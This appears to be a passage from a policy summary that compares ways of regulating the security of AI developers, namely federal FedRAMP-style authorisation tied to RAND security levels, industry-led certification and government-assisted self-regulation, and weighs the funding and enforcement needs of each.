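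**Authorisation for federal use** would extend FedRAMP to AI developers whose models government agencies use. The lowest tier would correspond to RAND's SL1 to SL3, the middle tier to SL4 and the highest to SL5. An accredited outside assessor would test the developer, and each authorisation would last for a set period, such as two years. The government could introduce this faster than a new law because it could use existing purchasing rules. For developers that take part, the assessment would cover the development environment as well as the approved cloud service. However, developers could choose not to take part, and those that sell only to agencies with less sensitive data could stop at the lowest tier.

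Under **industry-led certification**, a consortium of developers and security specialists would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's findings. Developers know their own systems best, so they might write more practical rules than a regulator and update them sooner. They may also take the rules more seriously if they helped to write them. But the consortium would need members to survive, so it would have a reason to keep the standards lenient and failures private. Experience with card scanners suggests that the consortium would need to test its auditors before trusting their certificates.

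**Self-regulation with government help** would impose no common standard, so developers that ignored security could continue to do so. Agencies would share intelligence about attackers, help develop technical standards, and give developers access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. This avoids the risk of stifling innovation and could help with problems that companies can't solve alone, such as recognising a foreign agent among job applicants. The same services would be useful under the other three models, so this one works better as an addition than as a complete policy.

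Mitch and colleagues tie the choice of model to how dangerous policymakers think the AI systems are and whether market incentives are strong enough. Strict government rules may be justified if a stolen system could cause a catastrophe, while one of the lighter models would suit a more moderate view of the danger.

The high ratings for government enforcement also depend on funding and staff. HIPAA has the force of law, but its regulator left the technical safeguards out of its audits. A law for AI developers would need a budget for engineers as well as powers to punish. If Congress did not provide the money, a well-run industry scheme might check more controls in practice, although it would miss any developer that refused to join.

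The government-enforced and industry-led plans both begin with developers registering their models. A regime could certify shared services separately and let each model's file refer to the result, which would avoid assessing the same services again for each model. When a certified service changes or fails an assessment, the regulator would immediately know which models depend on it.
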